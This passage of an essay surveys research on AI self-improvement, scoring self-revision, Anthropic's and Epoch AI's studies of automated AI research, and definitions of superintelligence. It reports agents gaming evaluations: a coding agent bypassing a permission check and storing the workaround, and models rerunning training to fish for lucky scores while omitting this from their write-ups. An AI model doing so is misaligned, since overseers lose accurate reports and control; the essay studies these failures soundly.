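The evidence on language models fits this pattern. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang note that Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output, stops improving after a few iterations. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of 34 ways to use extra computing power on each answer. The largest gain was 7.1 percentage points, and it took about 20 times as much computing power.

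Levelling off is often harmless. A faster way to multiply matrices is useful even if nobody can improve it further. It is more worrying when the score keeps rising but the quality it should measure does not. Chen and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues on reward models, programs trained to predict how people would rate an answer. When developers optimise a system hard enough against a reward model, the true quality of its answers peaks and then falls.

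Gong and colleagues give an example of how such a fault can persist. A coding agent finds a way around a permission check, gets a high score for finishing the task, and saves the workaround as a reusable skill. If the evaluator rewards finished tasks and doesn't check permissions, it will keep selecting agents that have this skill. The evaluator was incomplete from the start, and although it hasn't changed, the omission matters more after more rounds of improvement.

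Chen and colleagues describe a related problem they call frame lock-in, in which a loop works properly but its objective is no longer worth pursuing. The loop can't detect this because it measures everything against that objective. AlphaEvolve's users can notice the problem and write a new scoring function. A system meant to run indefinitely without people would have to do this itself.

### What can go wrong when a system judges itself

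Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers as the hardest evaluators to fool, followed by tests that run the code, learned judges such as language models, and finally a model's own confidence. They observe that systems with evaluators higher on this list have shown stronger self-improvement, though they describe this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The evaluators that are hardest to fool also cover the fewest tasks. For example, a proof checker can verify that a theorem follows from its axioms, but it doesn't assess whether the theorem is worth proving.

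If a system evaluates its own answers, training can reinforce its errors. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60 percent of the time and the correct answer the other 40 percent. Its developers have no answer key, so they reward each answer in proportion to how often the model gives it. If every round of training multiplies each answer's share by its current frequency and rescales the total to 100 percent, the wrong answer's share rises to 69, 84 and then 96 percent. Anyone who tracks only how consistent the answers are would see this as progress.

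Chen and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop. They cite research by Tan and colleagues, which found that training methods that base the reward on a model's confidence give too much reward to confident mistakes. They also describe the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of new information per round fell by 55 percent, as the models increasingly reworded what they already had. It rose again after a single verification step was added in the third round.

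A second danger is collapse, in which a model trained on its own output gradually loses variety. If a fact appears in one of every 500 texts a model writes, and the next model trains on 1,000 of those texts, there is a 14 percent chance that none of them contains the fact, so the new model cannot learn it. These chance losses accumulate over the generations. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output lose the rare parts of the original data and degenerate. Hector Zenil has since argued more generally that degeneration follows if the share of outside information in training falls towards zero.

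Neither result shows that self-improvement must fail, because developers can keep adding outside information. Chen and colleagues conclude that purely closed loops degrade but that no practical system has to be purely closed. Nobody has worked out how much outside information is needed.

A sound evaluator doesn't guarantee stability either. Chen and colleagues describe experiments by Lin in which a code-writing model was trained with a reward that checked its answers. Its success rate rose and then collapsed within a single run, sometimes almost to zero. Training dynamics caused the collapse, so external checks seem necessary but not sufficient for sustained improvement.

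The best sign that a system might correct its own evaluator comes from A-Evolve-Training, an autonomous system that Chen and colleagues also discuss. It managed the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter language model for several weeks without human involvement. The result scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, placing eighth out of roughly 4,000, and the best human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, the system's internal score kept setting records while its external results stayed flat. The system detected this and began to treat high internal scores as evidence against a candidate. It could do so only because it had an external result to compare with, and people had chosen the objective.

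Chen and colleagues call the evaluator the bottleneck that recurs throughout the field. They divide the problem of evaluating research into two parts. The first is judging whether a proposed project is sound, which researchers can at least test. On a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals, twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic. The second is deciding which questions to consider and noticing when one is no longer worth answering. None of the evaluators they list can do this, because each needs a target before it can judge anything.

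### A difference of kind or degree

Chen and colleagues treat bounded and open-ended improvement as different phenomena. The survey by Gong and colleagues, published two months later, makes the boundary look more gradual. It separates three dimensions:

- Persistence is how long a change lasts.
- Mutable scope is what the system can modify.
- Loop closure is how much of the cycle the system carries out without outside intervention.

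A system can be high on one dimension and low on another. A chatbot that revises an answer without help has a fairly closed loop, but the revision has no effect on its next conversation. AlphaEvolve's improvements can remain in Google's software for years, but it can edit only the code that a user has marked.

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu et al., 2026) divides the field even more finely, using nine design dimensions. It describes Hyperagents, in which the part that proposes improvements can itself be modified. Another design, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, develops its evaluators alongside its agents. AlphaEvolve already has an option to improve some of its own prompts. Designers can make one component modifiable at a time, so it is hard to say where fixed-target optimisation becomes general self-revision.

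Whether revising oneself in general differs in kind from optimising a fixed target depends on the evaluator. If an outside check can reject changes, it will eventually reject some that follow from a mistaken standard of "better", provided it covers the relevant fault. If the system can overrule every check, it can use a mistaken standard to approve that same standard. Giving a system control of its prompts or tools doesn't create this problem.

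But outside control also comes in degrees. A system might write nine of its ten tests, or face an independent examiner every hundredth round. The difference in design is therefore one of degree. The effects could still differ in kind if improvement turns into collapse once outside information falls below some threshold, but nobody has found such a threshold.

The Gödel machine shows that "fixed evaluator" is also ambiguous. The machine can change almost everything about itself, including its utility function, but it must first prove that the first change is worthwhile under the original utility function, taking into account all the later changes that follow from it. Its ways of judging can therefore change completely while its original purpose still governs the result. Although it is the most general self-reviser of the four designs, on this reading it keeps optimising its original target.

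Gong and colleagues stress that their dimensions are not levels of intelligence. Stockfish is superhuman at chess but never rewrites its own code. A weak language model with permission to edit its own code and tests would rank high on scope and loop closure but would probably make itself worse.

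## How self-revision is measured

A test score describes a system at one moment, so measuring self-revision takes at least two scores and a way to tell what caused the difference. Przemyslaw Chojecki set out a procedure for this in November 2025 in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*. The name refers to Nikolai Kardashev, an astronomer who ranked civilisations by how much energy they could use. Chojecki's Autonomous AI scale scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including planning, memory, coordination and self-revision. The scores help determine the system's level, from 0 for fixed automation to 4 for full AGI, with a further level for superintelligence.

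### Scoring a single revision

The basic unit is a revision event, in which a system changes its own model, policy or workflow without using labels from people. Testers score the system before and after the change, on tasks it could not use while working out the change. They also score a frozen control, in effect an unchanged copy, at the same two times. The net gain is

Δ = (system after − system before) − (control after − control before).

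Economists call this difference-in-differences. The control matters because an agent's score can rise for reasons unrelated to the revision, such as a website it relies on becoming easier to use.

Chojecki then multiplies the net gain by an autonomy factor, ρ, which is the average of three shares:

- Proposing is 1 if the agent came up with the change and 0 if a person specified it.
- Implementing is the fraction of the edits that the agent made automatically.
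- Validating is the fraction of the acceptance checks that ran without human judgement.

The self-revision score adds up the results for all the revisions in a reporting period and divides by an anchor Z, the total gain that testers have set as a target:

self-revision = (1/Z) × the sum of ρ × max(Δ, 0), capped at 1.

In Chojecki's example, an agent gives itself a new index for searching documents. Its search precision rises from 0.78 to 0.84, while the frozen control's rises from 0.78 to 0.80. The net gain is 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04. The autonomy factor is 0.9, which would be right if the agent proposed the change, made all the edits and automated 70 percent of the checks. Multiplying the net gain by this factor gives 0.036, and dividing that by an anchor of 0.10 gives 0.36.

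Level 3 requires 0.4, so this revision alone falls just short. Two of them would score 0.72, which is above the 0.6 required for level 4. (Testers can also rescale the result between a baseline and a target, which would change these figures.)

### From revisions to levels

A second measure, the self-improvement coefficient κ, is the capability a system gains per unit of resources:

κ = change in the composite index / change in cumulative resources.

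κ is the rise in the composite index, which combines all ten axes, per unit of resources used. Resources include computing time, model fees and human operators' time, all converted into one unit. If the index rises from 0.50 to 0.53 while the system uses 10 units, κ is 0.003. A company that doubled its spending at the same κ would improve its system twice as fast, so κ measures the efficiency of improvement, not its speed.

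Chojecki also defines the curvature of improvement, which is positive if κ rises as the system uses more resources. This comes closer to recursive self-improvement, in which each gain makes further gains easier. However, curvature is optional for levels 2 to 4.

The scale has two further tests, which Chojecki calls closures. For maintenance closure, a system must keep at least 80 percent of its index for seven days while testers change the interfaces and software libraries it depends on, without anyone patching the system. For expansion closure, a system must find and install a new kind of tool and do significantly better on tasks that need that tool. The improvement must disappear when testers take the tool away. Both tests are different from loop closure, whose nearest equivalent on this scale is the autonomy factor.

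| Level | Self-revision score | Improvement per unit of resources | Closure tests | Some other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Fixed automation | 0 | None | None | Autonomy of 0.95 on scripted work |
| 1: Agentic language model | 0 | None | None | Autonomy of 0.5, planning of 0.3, at least three tools |
| 2: Self-improving AI | Above 0 | Above 0 for seven days in at least one domain | Maintenance | Autonomy of 0.6, planning of 0.5 |
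| 3: "Baby AGI" | 0.4 | At least κ* in several domains | Expansion | Planning of 0.7, coordination of 0.5, project memory over 30 days |
| 4: Full AGI | 0.6 | At least κ* across domains, sustained | Both, sustained | Planning of 0.9, coordination of 0.7, parity with human professionals in every family of tasks |

### Problems with the scale

Chojecki illustrates the scale with four imaginary agents, whose scores come from a simulation, and tests no real ones. He describes the tasks in words and leaves the benchmark to later work. One agent reaches level 2, and another, with a self-revision score of 0.38, approaches level 3. The example shows how testers might report results, but it is not evidence that the levels correspond to real differences between systems.

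The thresholds are also stipulated. Nothing changes in a system at a self-revision score of 0.4, and testers could move the search example up to that threshold by lowering the anchor from 0.10 to 0.09. Chojecki gives no value for κ*, the rate of improvement that levels 3 and 4 require. Testers have to publish a value in advance, which prevents them from adjusting it to suit a result but doesn't determine what the value should be.

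A more basic problem is that the composite index is a weighted geometric mean, so a system that scores 0 on self-revision gets an index of 0, even with full marks on every other axis. An AI that proved major theorems but changed only when its developers retrained it would have the same index as a simple script. Chojecki's own table doesn't follow this formula. One of his hypothetical agents never revises itself but has an index of 0.40, the arithmetic mean of its scores.

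Similarly, a system that never revises itself can't get past level 1. That is defensible for a scale of autonomy, but harder to defend when level 4 is called "full AGI", because a system could match professionals at every task and still be at level 1.

The index is also very sensitive to a system's first revision. For a software agent with full marks on the other axes, raising the self-revision score from 0 to 0.01 lifts the index from 0 to 0.51, while going from 0.01 to 0.36 adds only another 0.35. Since κ is the slope of this index, one trivial revision could make a system look like an extremely efficient self-improver. If a system stopped revising itself because it had nothing left to fix, its index would fall to 0 once its last revision dropped out of the reporting period, and it would then fail the maintenance test.

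Random error can also inflate the score. Harmful revisions count as zero instead of as negative numbers, so lucky and unlucky measurements don't cancel out. Suppose each of the four scores in the comparison has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. A revision that does nothing then gets an average credit of about 0.008. With an autonomy factor of 0.9 and an anchor of 0.10, six such revisions would score 0.43 on average, enough for level 3. A system could also damage itself and then get credit for the repair.

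Testers who followed Chojecki's other rules would catch much of this. He requires ablations, in which testers switch a change off to see whether the gain disappears. In his self-revision task, a system can adopt only changes that pass significance tests. A system that kept breaking and repairing itself would also show no overall rise in its index. But if testers published the self-revision score without these checks, it would be close to a count of attempts.

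Even a well-measured score wouldn't show how general the self-revision was. The 0.04 in the example is a gain in search precision, and it counts as much as a gain of 0.04 across every kind of task. Only the requirement for improvement in several domains accounts for breadth. The autonomy factor has a similar gap, because a system that never decides what to change still scores two thirds if it makes all the edits and runs all the checks.

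The system also has no control over the tasks that testers use to score it. Sound measurement requires this, but it means the scale measures only gains against a fixed evaluator. If a system worked out a better standard and improved by that standard alone, its score would stay the same.

### AI in Anthropic's own development

A frozen control would be most informative at AI companies, but also hardest to arrange there. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how far the company's AI, Claude, has taken over the work of developing AI. Until 2023, people wrote all the code. They then began to copy short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 coding agents edited whole files. By mid-2026, agents ran code themselves and delegated hours of work to other agents. In a final stage, which Anthropic does not date, AI would build and train its own successors.

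| Measure | Earlier | Later | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) | Doesn't show who decided what to build |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 1 (2024, as the baseline) | 8 times as much (second quarter of 2026) | Counts lines, whatever their quality |
| Researchers' output compared with having no AI | Not given | 4 times as much (March 2026) | Median guess of 130 employees |
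| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (about November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) | Another Claude judges success |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) | People fix the goal and the checks |

Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that the real benefit in March was probably somewhat less than fourfold. The figures get smaller as they come closer to measuring AI progress itself. Engineers merged 8 times as much code and researchers guessed that their output was 4 times as high, but METR later estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was only about twice its historical rate.

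Most of the entries in the table also lack a control. Anthropic's staff, computing power and tools all changed after 2024, so the whole rise in code per engineer can't be attributed to Claude. The researchers polled were asked for a comparison with a world without AI, but they had to imagine that world.

The test with the small model is better controlled. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same training code and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, and that real training runs would not get 52 times faster.

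This is strong evidence of superhuman fixed-target optimisation, at least on this task. It is weaker evidence of self-revision, because the speed-up rose from 3 to 52 over several new models that Anthropic trained. Claude gave some help with this, but the test can't measure how much of the improvement came from that help.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave Claude more freedom, asking a team of Claude agents to work out how a weaker model could supervise the training of a stronger one. The score ran from 0 percent, for a strong model that does no better than its weak supervisor, to 100 percent, for one trained on the correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing.

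The agents came up with the hypotheses and designed every experiment, which is much more than speeding up engineering. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. In Chojecki's terms, the agents had a high autonomy factor, but the net gain for a system like Claude itself may have been small.

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement directly. It took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude everything up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the first Claude's choice with the researcher's. It preferred the model's choice 51 percent of the time when testing the best model of November 2025, and 64 percent with the best model of April 2026.

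The 64 percent doesn't mean Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. The improvement between models is more informative than either percentage, unless the judge just favors the style of newer models.

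As of June 2026, people at Anthropic still decided which problems mattered, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. They also reviewed code, and their reviews had become a bottleneck because Claude wrote so much code. An automated reviewer now also reads every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

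Anthropic argues that progress could become much faster even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, because most AI research consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If setting directions is 5 percent of the work and AI did the other 95 percent instantly, research could go up to 20 times faster, given enough chips for the experiments. This argument about speed is reasonable, but people in such a laboratory would still decide what counts as an improvement, so its work would be extremely fast engineering rather than general self-revision.

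OpenAI has published a figure for how much work its agents do. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company's research organisation logs 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June 2026 agents still did less work than people. However, an agent that spends three days on a useless experiment raises the figure as much as one that spends three days finding a better training method.

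### Can a model invent a training method?

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could find a new way to train models, one step that any self-improving AI would need to take. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training, and asked each to invent a better one. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics chip time and no internet access.

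Epoch AI compared the agents' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published the method recently, and neither model had seen it. Epoch AI could therefore express each agent's result as a share of the gain that the researchers had achieved.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of that gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15 percent, and even this seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

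Both models overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If ten runs are equally good on average, the best will typically score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol didn't mention them.

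This error would build up if nobody checked. An agent that adopted its lucky results as improvements would soon have a long list of revisions recorded as successful and little or no extra ability. The same weakness lets useless revisions earn credit on Chojecki's scale, and here two real systems exploited it without anyone asking them to.

Knowing the published method helped the models less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, had probably seen it in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning the source. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several experiments went badly. No model matched the original, even when Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the paper. The agents had trouble getting a known idea to work, in addition to lacking original ideas.

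The experiment covers only one invention, and a different one might have suited the models better. But the design is a good test of the distinction between self-revision and faster engineering. The agents could already write and run the training code, and Epoch AI gave them a clear measure of success, so they lacked only a better method. Even if they had found one, humans would still have set the measure of success. Owen and Bye also say that progress has been exceptionally fast, and that recent models do far better on the task than models from a year earlier would have.

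### Research without a score to raise

Much of AI research has no single number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced shadow evaluations to test this kind of work. Each evaluation gives an agent the main question of a good paper that isn't yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

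The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model for analysing tables starts receiving a different kind of data. For each paper's question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and a separate budget for running experiments on graphics chips.

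The agents handled the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, which surprised the team's collaborators. Before the results came in, nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, close to the authors' early ideas, but dropped them after small experiments that could not have shown whether they were right. The agent working on personas planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, then spent the remaining days writing up the negative result.

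Each agent could also ask another AI to review its draft. In about fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the human graders later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither looked for a better approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it. If so, developers could use AI reviewers to train AI to do better research. But the AI reviewer rejected both papers, as a reviewer that rejects everything would have, so the experiment can't show whether the AI recognises good work.

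The most direct evidence on self-revision comes from a side experiment. After some pilot runs, the team asked Fable 5 to study the logs and improve the scaffold, the software that gave the research agent its instructions and tools. Fable 5 read too much into a single example, rewrote rules throughout the scaffold and left the main problems in place. By contrast, the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine improved by changing their own tools and workflow. This is probably because the Darwin Gödel Machine could test every change on a coding benchmark, whereas properly testing one change to a research scaffold would take a six-day run and an expert's review.

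Fable 5 may not have been a fair choice, though. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. This could explain some of the model's trouble with the scaffold, and also makes its failure in Epoch AI's experiment harder to interpret.

To check whether the agent software had caused the main result, the team repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. Sol found real data to work with, whereas the first agent had relied mainly on artificial changes to its data. But Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution.

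Sol also reported its work honestly this time. It recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding, whereas it had inflated its results for Epoch AI. Perhaps a numerical target led it to raise the number by any available means, but two experiments are too few to be sure.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers are also, by their own account, known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. These limitations are unlikely to have turned good papers into clear rejections. It is less certain whether the result matters for self-improvement. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on raising well-defined scores. If it is mostly raising scores, as Anthropic suggests, agents could greatly speed up AI development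 while still failing this test.

### Newer models and wider tests

Some of these weaknesses may already be shrinking. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which Opus 4.8 and other models could keep notes on a complex board game but played no better after 30 attempts. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that later models, Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4, are the first to improve substantially over ten games on Epoch AI's board-game benchmark. This is a modest kind of self-revision, since the models change how they play but not the rules or what counts as winning.

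Choosing what to measure still seems difficult. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a benchmark of 25 machine-learning research problems on which agents have 12 hours to develop their own experiments and metrics. All five models tested missed the target.

Other tests keep the metrics fixed, even when their names suggest something broader. OpenRSI is named after recursive self-improvement, and its agents try to improve on a human recipe for developing a model while fixed programs check the results. Its planned tasks are very large, including one that uses more than 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips per run. A high score would be impressive and commercially valuable, but it would be evidence of optimisation towards a fixed target.

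*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) warns that the abilities AI research requires are also getting harder to measure. One alternative to building ever harder tests is to track how much of the research AI does. Epoch AI has divided the research done at a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Repeating the ratings over time would show which tasks still depend on people. The individual ratings would be more useful than their average. If AI scored 5 on 57 of 60 tasks but 0 on choosing problems, judging results and abandoning failing approaches, the average would be 4.75 even though people would still be directing the research.

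## Superintelligence as outperforming humans

Most definitions of superintelligence require a system to outperform people, whether it got that ability from its developers or by changing itself. They differ on which people it has to outperform, at which tasks and by how much.

### Bostrom's three forms

In 1998 Nick Bostrom compared a superintelligence with the best human brains. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it more loosely, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest, and this has become the standard definition. It doesn't specify the comparison group, since "human" could mean a typical person, the best expert in each field or a whole profession working together.

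Bostrom distinguishes three forms:

- Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing cognitive system in many very general domains.
- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

Speed is the easiest advantage over humans to quantify. Bostrom imagines a computer emulation of a human brain that runs 10,000 times as fast as the original. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do nearly a thousand years of thinking in one working day. But the comparison is with a single mind, and Bostrom doesn't say whose. A sped-up emulation of a mediocre physicist might do far more physics than the original without doing it any better.

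Collective superintelligence has to be measured against organisations as well as individuals. A large company already outperforms each of its employees at many things, so if outperforming individuals were enough, many large companies would already qualify. Bostrom avoids this by comparing a collective with all existing systems, including companies and research fields. The threshold therefore rises whenever human organisations improve.

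The quality form has no obvious unit. Speed can be measured by how many times faster one mind is than another, but "vastly smarter at the same speed" needs some other scale. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence of any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so the distinction may not matter much in the long run, though it still matters when deciding whether a particular system qualifies.

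### DeepMind's research-field standard

Genewein and colleagues set a much more specific standard. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology, textbooks and other cultural resources of 2010. It must also finish about ten or more times faster. With 30,000 experts, for example, the system would have about one year to produce something better than the result of 300,000 person-years of work. It must be able to do this for virtually all tasks and domains of human interest.

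The human group is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. Genewein and colleagues compare AI with groups partly because one AI system may consist of millions of copies running at once, so it is unclear whether to treat it as an individual. The group is judged by the best result it could achieve under any arrangement, including leaving the task to its most talented member. This matters for tasks such as writing a poem, where 30,000 people writing together would probably do worse than one.

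The standard is deliberately high. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. They don't try to define the exact threshold because they see intelligence as a continuum. They base this view on the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical average of performance over all computable tasks.

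In November, *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) described the stage beyond AGI as moving from philosophical speculation to empirical research. It covers four routes to superintelligence: scaling up models and data, new technical paradigms, better coordination among agents, and recursive self-improvement. On DeepMind's view, then, self-improvement is one way to become superintelligent, and a system that reached the same performance by another route would also qualify.

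### Why the experts have 2010 technology

People can do more with better tools, so the human baseline rises as tools improve. Genewein and colleagues point out that if the experts could use anything they might invent, they could build a superintelligence first and have it do the task. No system could then outperform humans at anything. Ten years of work from a 2010 starting point would not be enough to build a superintelligence.

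The decade from 2010 offers a rough check. By 2020 researchers had built GPT-3, which was far from superintelligent, so Genewein and colleagues seem to be right. But DeepMind had also built AlphaFold 2, which predicted many protein structures almost as accurately as laboratory experiments. If the hypothetical experts may invent new tools during their decade, the human baseline for predicting protein structures is roughly AlphaFold 2's performance. The baseline is far lower, and AlphaFold already exceeds it, if they may use only the tools of 2010. Genewein and colleagues don't say which they mean, though their remark about building a superintelligence makes sense only if the experts can invent new tools.

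Comparing AI with the humans of a fixed date keeps the threshold constant, which helps forecasters, but it will describe real people less and less accurately. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI workload will fall by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Researchers in 2036 could routinely use AI that only the richest companies can afford now. A new system might easily beat the experts of 2010 but do no better than those researchers using their ordinary tools.

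Genewein and colleagues considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. This definition needs no date for its human baseline, which stays current because the people can use the system itself. This is close to Cotra's supremacy, the point at which an economic sector would produce more without its human workers.

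They rejected this definition for two reasons. First, it could be much harder to meet. Suppose a system answers 95 percent of very hard questions correctly, while people working without it answer 40 percent correctly. If people working with the system can catch and correct half of its mistakes, together they get 97.5 percent. The system then doesn't meet the definition, because people still contribute something, even though it is far better than they are. Second, the definition could be misunderstood to mean that people would have no role. Even if they had no cognitive work to add, somebody would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

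The second reason is mostly an objection to the word "obsolescence". The first is more substantial, but whether it counts against the definition depends on what the definition is for. A government that wants a warning before AI overtakes its scientists would get it too late if it relied on the obsolescence definition. But the definition measures exactly what a hospital needs to know when deciding whether doctors should keep checking an AI's diagnoses.

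### An economic definition

Shane Legg, who co-wrote "Levels of AGI" and *From AGI to ASI*, has since co-authored a third definition. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model an economy in which people and AI agents form firms. In their main example, each worker has separate scores for coding, writing and coordination, which is how well the worker functions as part of a group. An ASI "exceeds every human on both tasks and in coordination" and also coordinates so well that larger firms are always more productive per worker.

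For a firm of m workers,

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1).

L is the firm's competence, the harmonic mean of its average coding and writing scores. The second factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. In the third factor, c is the firm's average coordination score. If c is below 1, coordination problems eventually outweigh the gains from size, and the best size is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 workers. If c is above 1, output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows.

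In the example, coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers score the reverse. Both have a coordination score of 0.75. The weaker skill holds back anyone working alone, so a lone coder or writer has a competence of 1.8 and produces 3.6 units. A firm of three coders and three writers has a competence of 5, and each member produces 13.8 units. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence", and it means a team can outperform an AI that would outperform any one of its members.

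For example, suppose an AI scores 9.5 on both tasks, higher than any human, but its copies can't coordinate at all, so c is 0. One copy produces 11.4 units, about three times as much as a lone specialist. But six copies working separately produce 68 units, fewer than the 83 produced by the team of six people. Imas and colleagues would call this AI "supercompetent" but not superintelligent.

Their definition does not directly compare AI with a group. It also requires no margin on the tasks themselves, so scores of 9.01 would be enough. The coordination threshold separates an ASI from a supercompetent AI, and near that threshold the difference is small. With the same task scores and a million copies of each, an AI with a coordination score of 1.01 would be only about 1.3 times as productive per copy as one with 0.99. The model predicts a sharp change only in enormous firms with enough customers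 to buy their output.

Superintelligence in this sense doesn't make people obsolete either. Just past the threshold, AI takes over the large market in the example, but human specialists keep their jobs in a smaller one because they can be cheaper than the computing power needed to replace them. Imas and colleagues add that this describes only the situation around the threshold, and they don't model what happens if AI keeps improving.

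### One system under eight definitions

Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, uses "full AGI" for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which Aguirre notes no single person can do. Its highest level, superintelligence, is for systems that far outperform collective human expertise, whether in generality, quality, speed or some other respect.

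Suppose a company builds a system that does every cognitive task slightly better than the best living expert and 20 times as fast. Extra copies are useless because they all try the same ideas. In a year, the system does 20 years of expert work, far less than a research field of 30,000 people does in a decade.

| Definition | Whom the system must beat | By how much | Verdict on this system |
|---|---|---|---|
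| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Much smarter | Superintelligent only if its speed counts |
| Bostrom's speed form | A human mind | Much faster | Superintelligent, if 20 times is enough |
| Bostrom's collective form | Any existing cognitive system | Vastly | Not superintelligent |
| Levels of AGI | Every individual | Any margin | Superintelligent |
| Aguirre's scale | All human experts combined | Far | Full AGI |
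| DeepMind's research-field standard | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years | A better result in a tenth of the time | Between AGI and superintelligence |
| Human obsolescence | Itself with human help | People add virtually nothing | Not superintelligent |
| The economic model | Every individual | Any margin, plus the coordination threshold | Supercompetent |

The AI Futures Project's gap rule would give another result, which would depend on how far the best professional in each field is ahead of the median professional.

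The verdicts could change even if the model stayed the same. If the company got copies to divide up the work perfectly, 15,000 of them could do 300,000 years of expert work in one year, which would meet DeepMind's standard. If their total output grew only with the square root of their number, the company would need 225 million copies. Both figures assume that the human experts lose nothing to coordination problems. Whether a model is superintelligent by DeepMind's standard therefore also depends on how many copies are running and how well they cooperate.

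AI agents are not yet very good at coordinating with each other. Imas and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which groups of agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of tasks, and in which adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39 to 70 percent worse. That research tested older models, but in September 2026 Noam Brown of OpenAI still attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. He gave most of the credit to single agents working for a long time.

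Writers disagree about whether groups of agents will do much better than single agents. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI itself may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that running large numbers of agents in parallel will bring dramatic gains.

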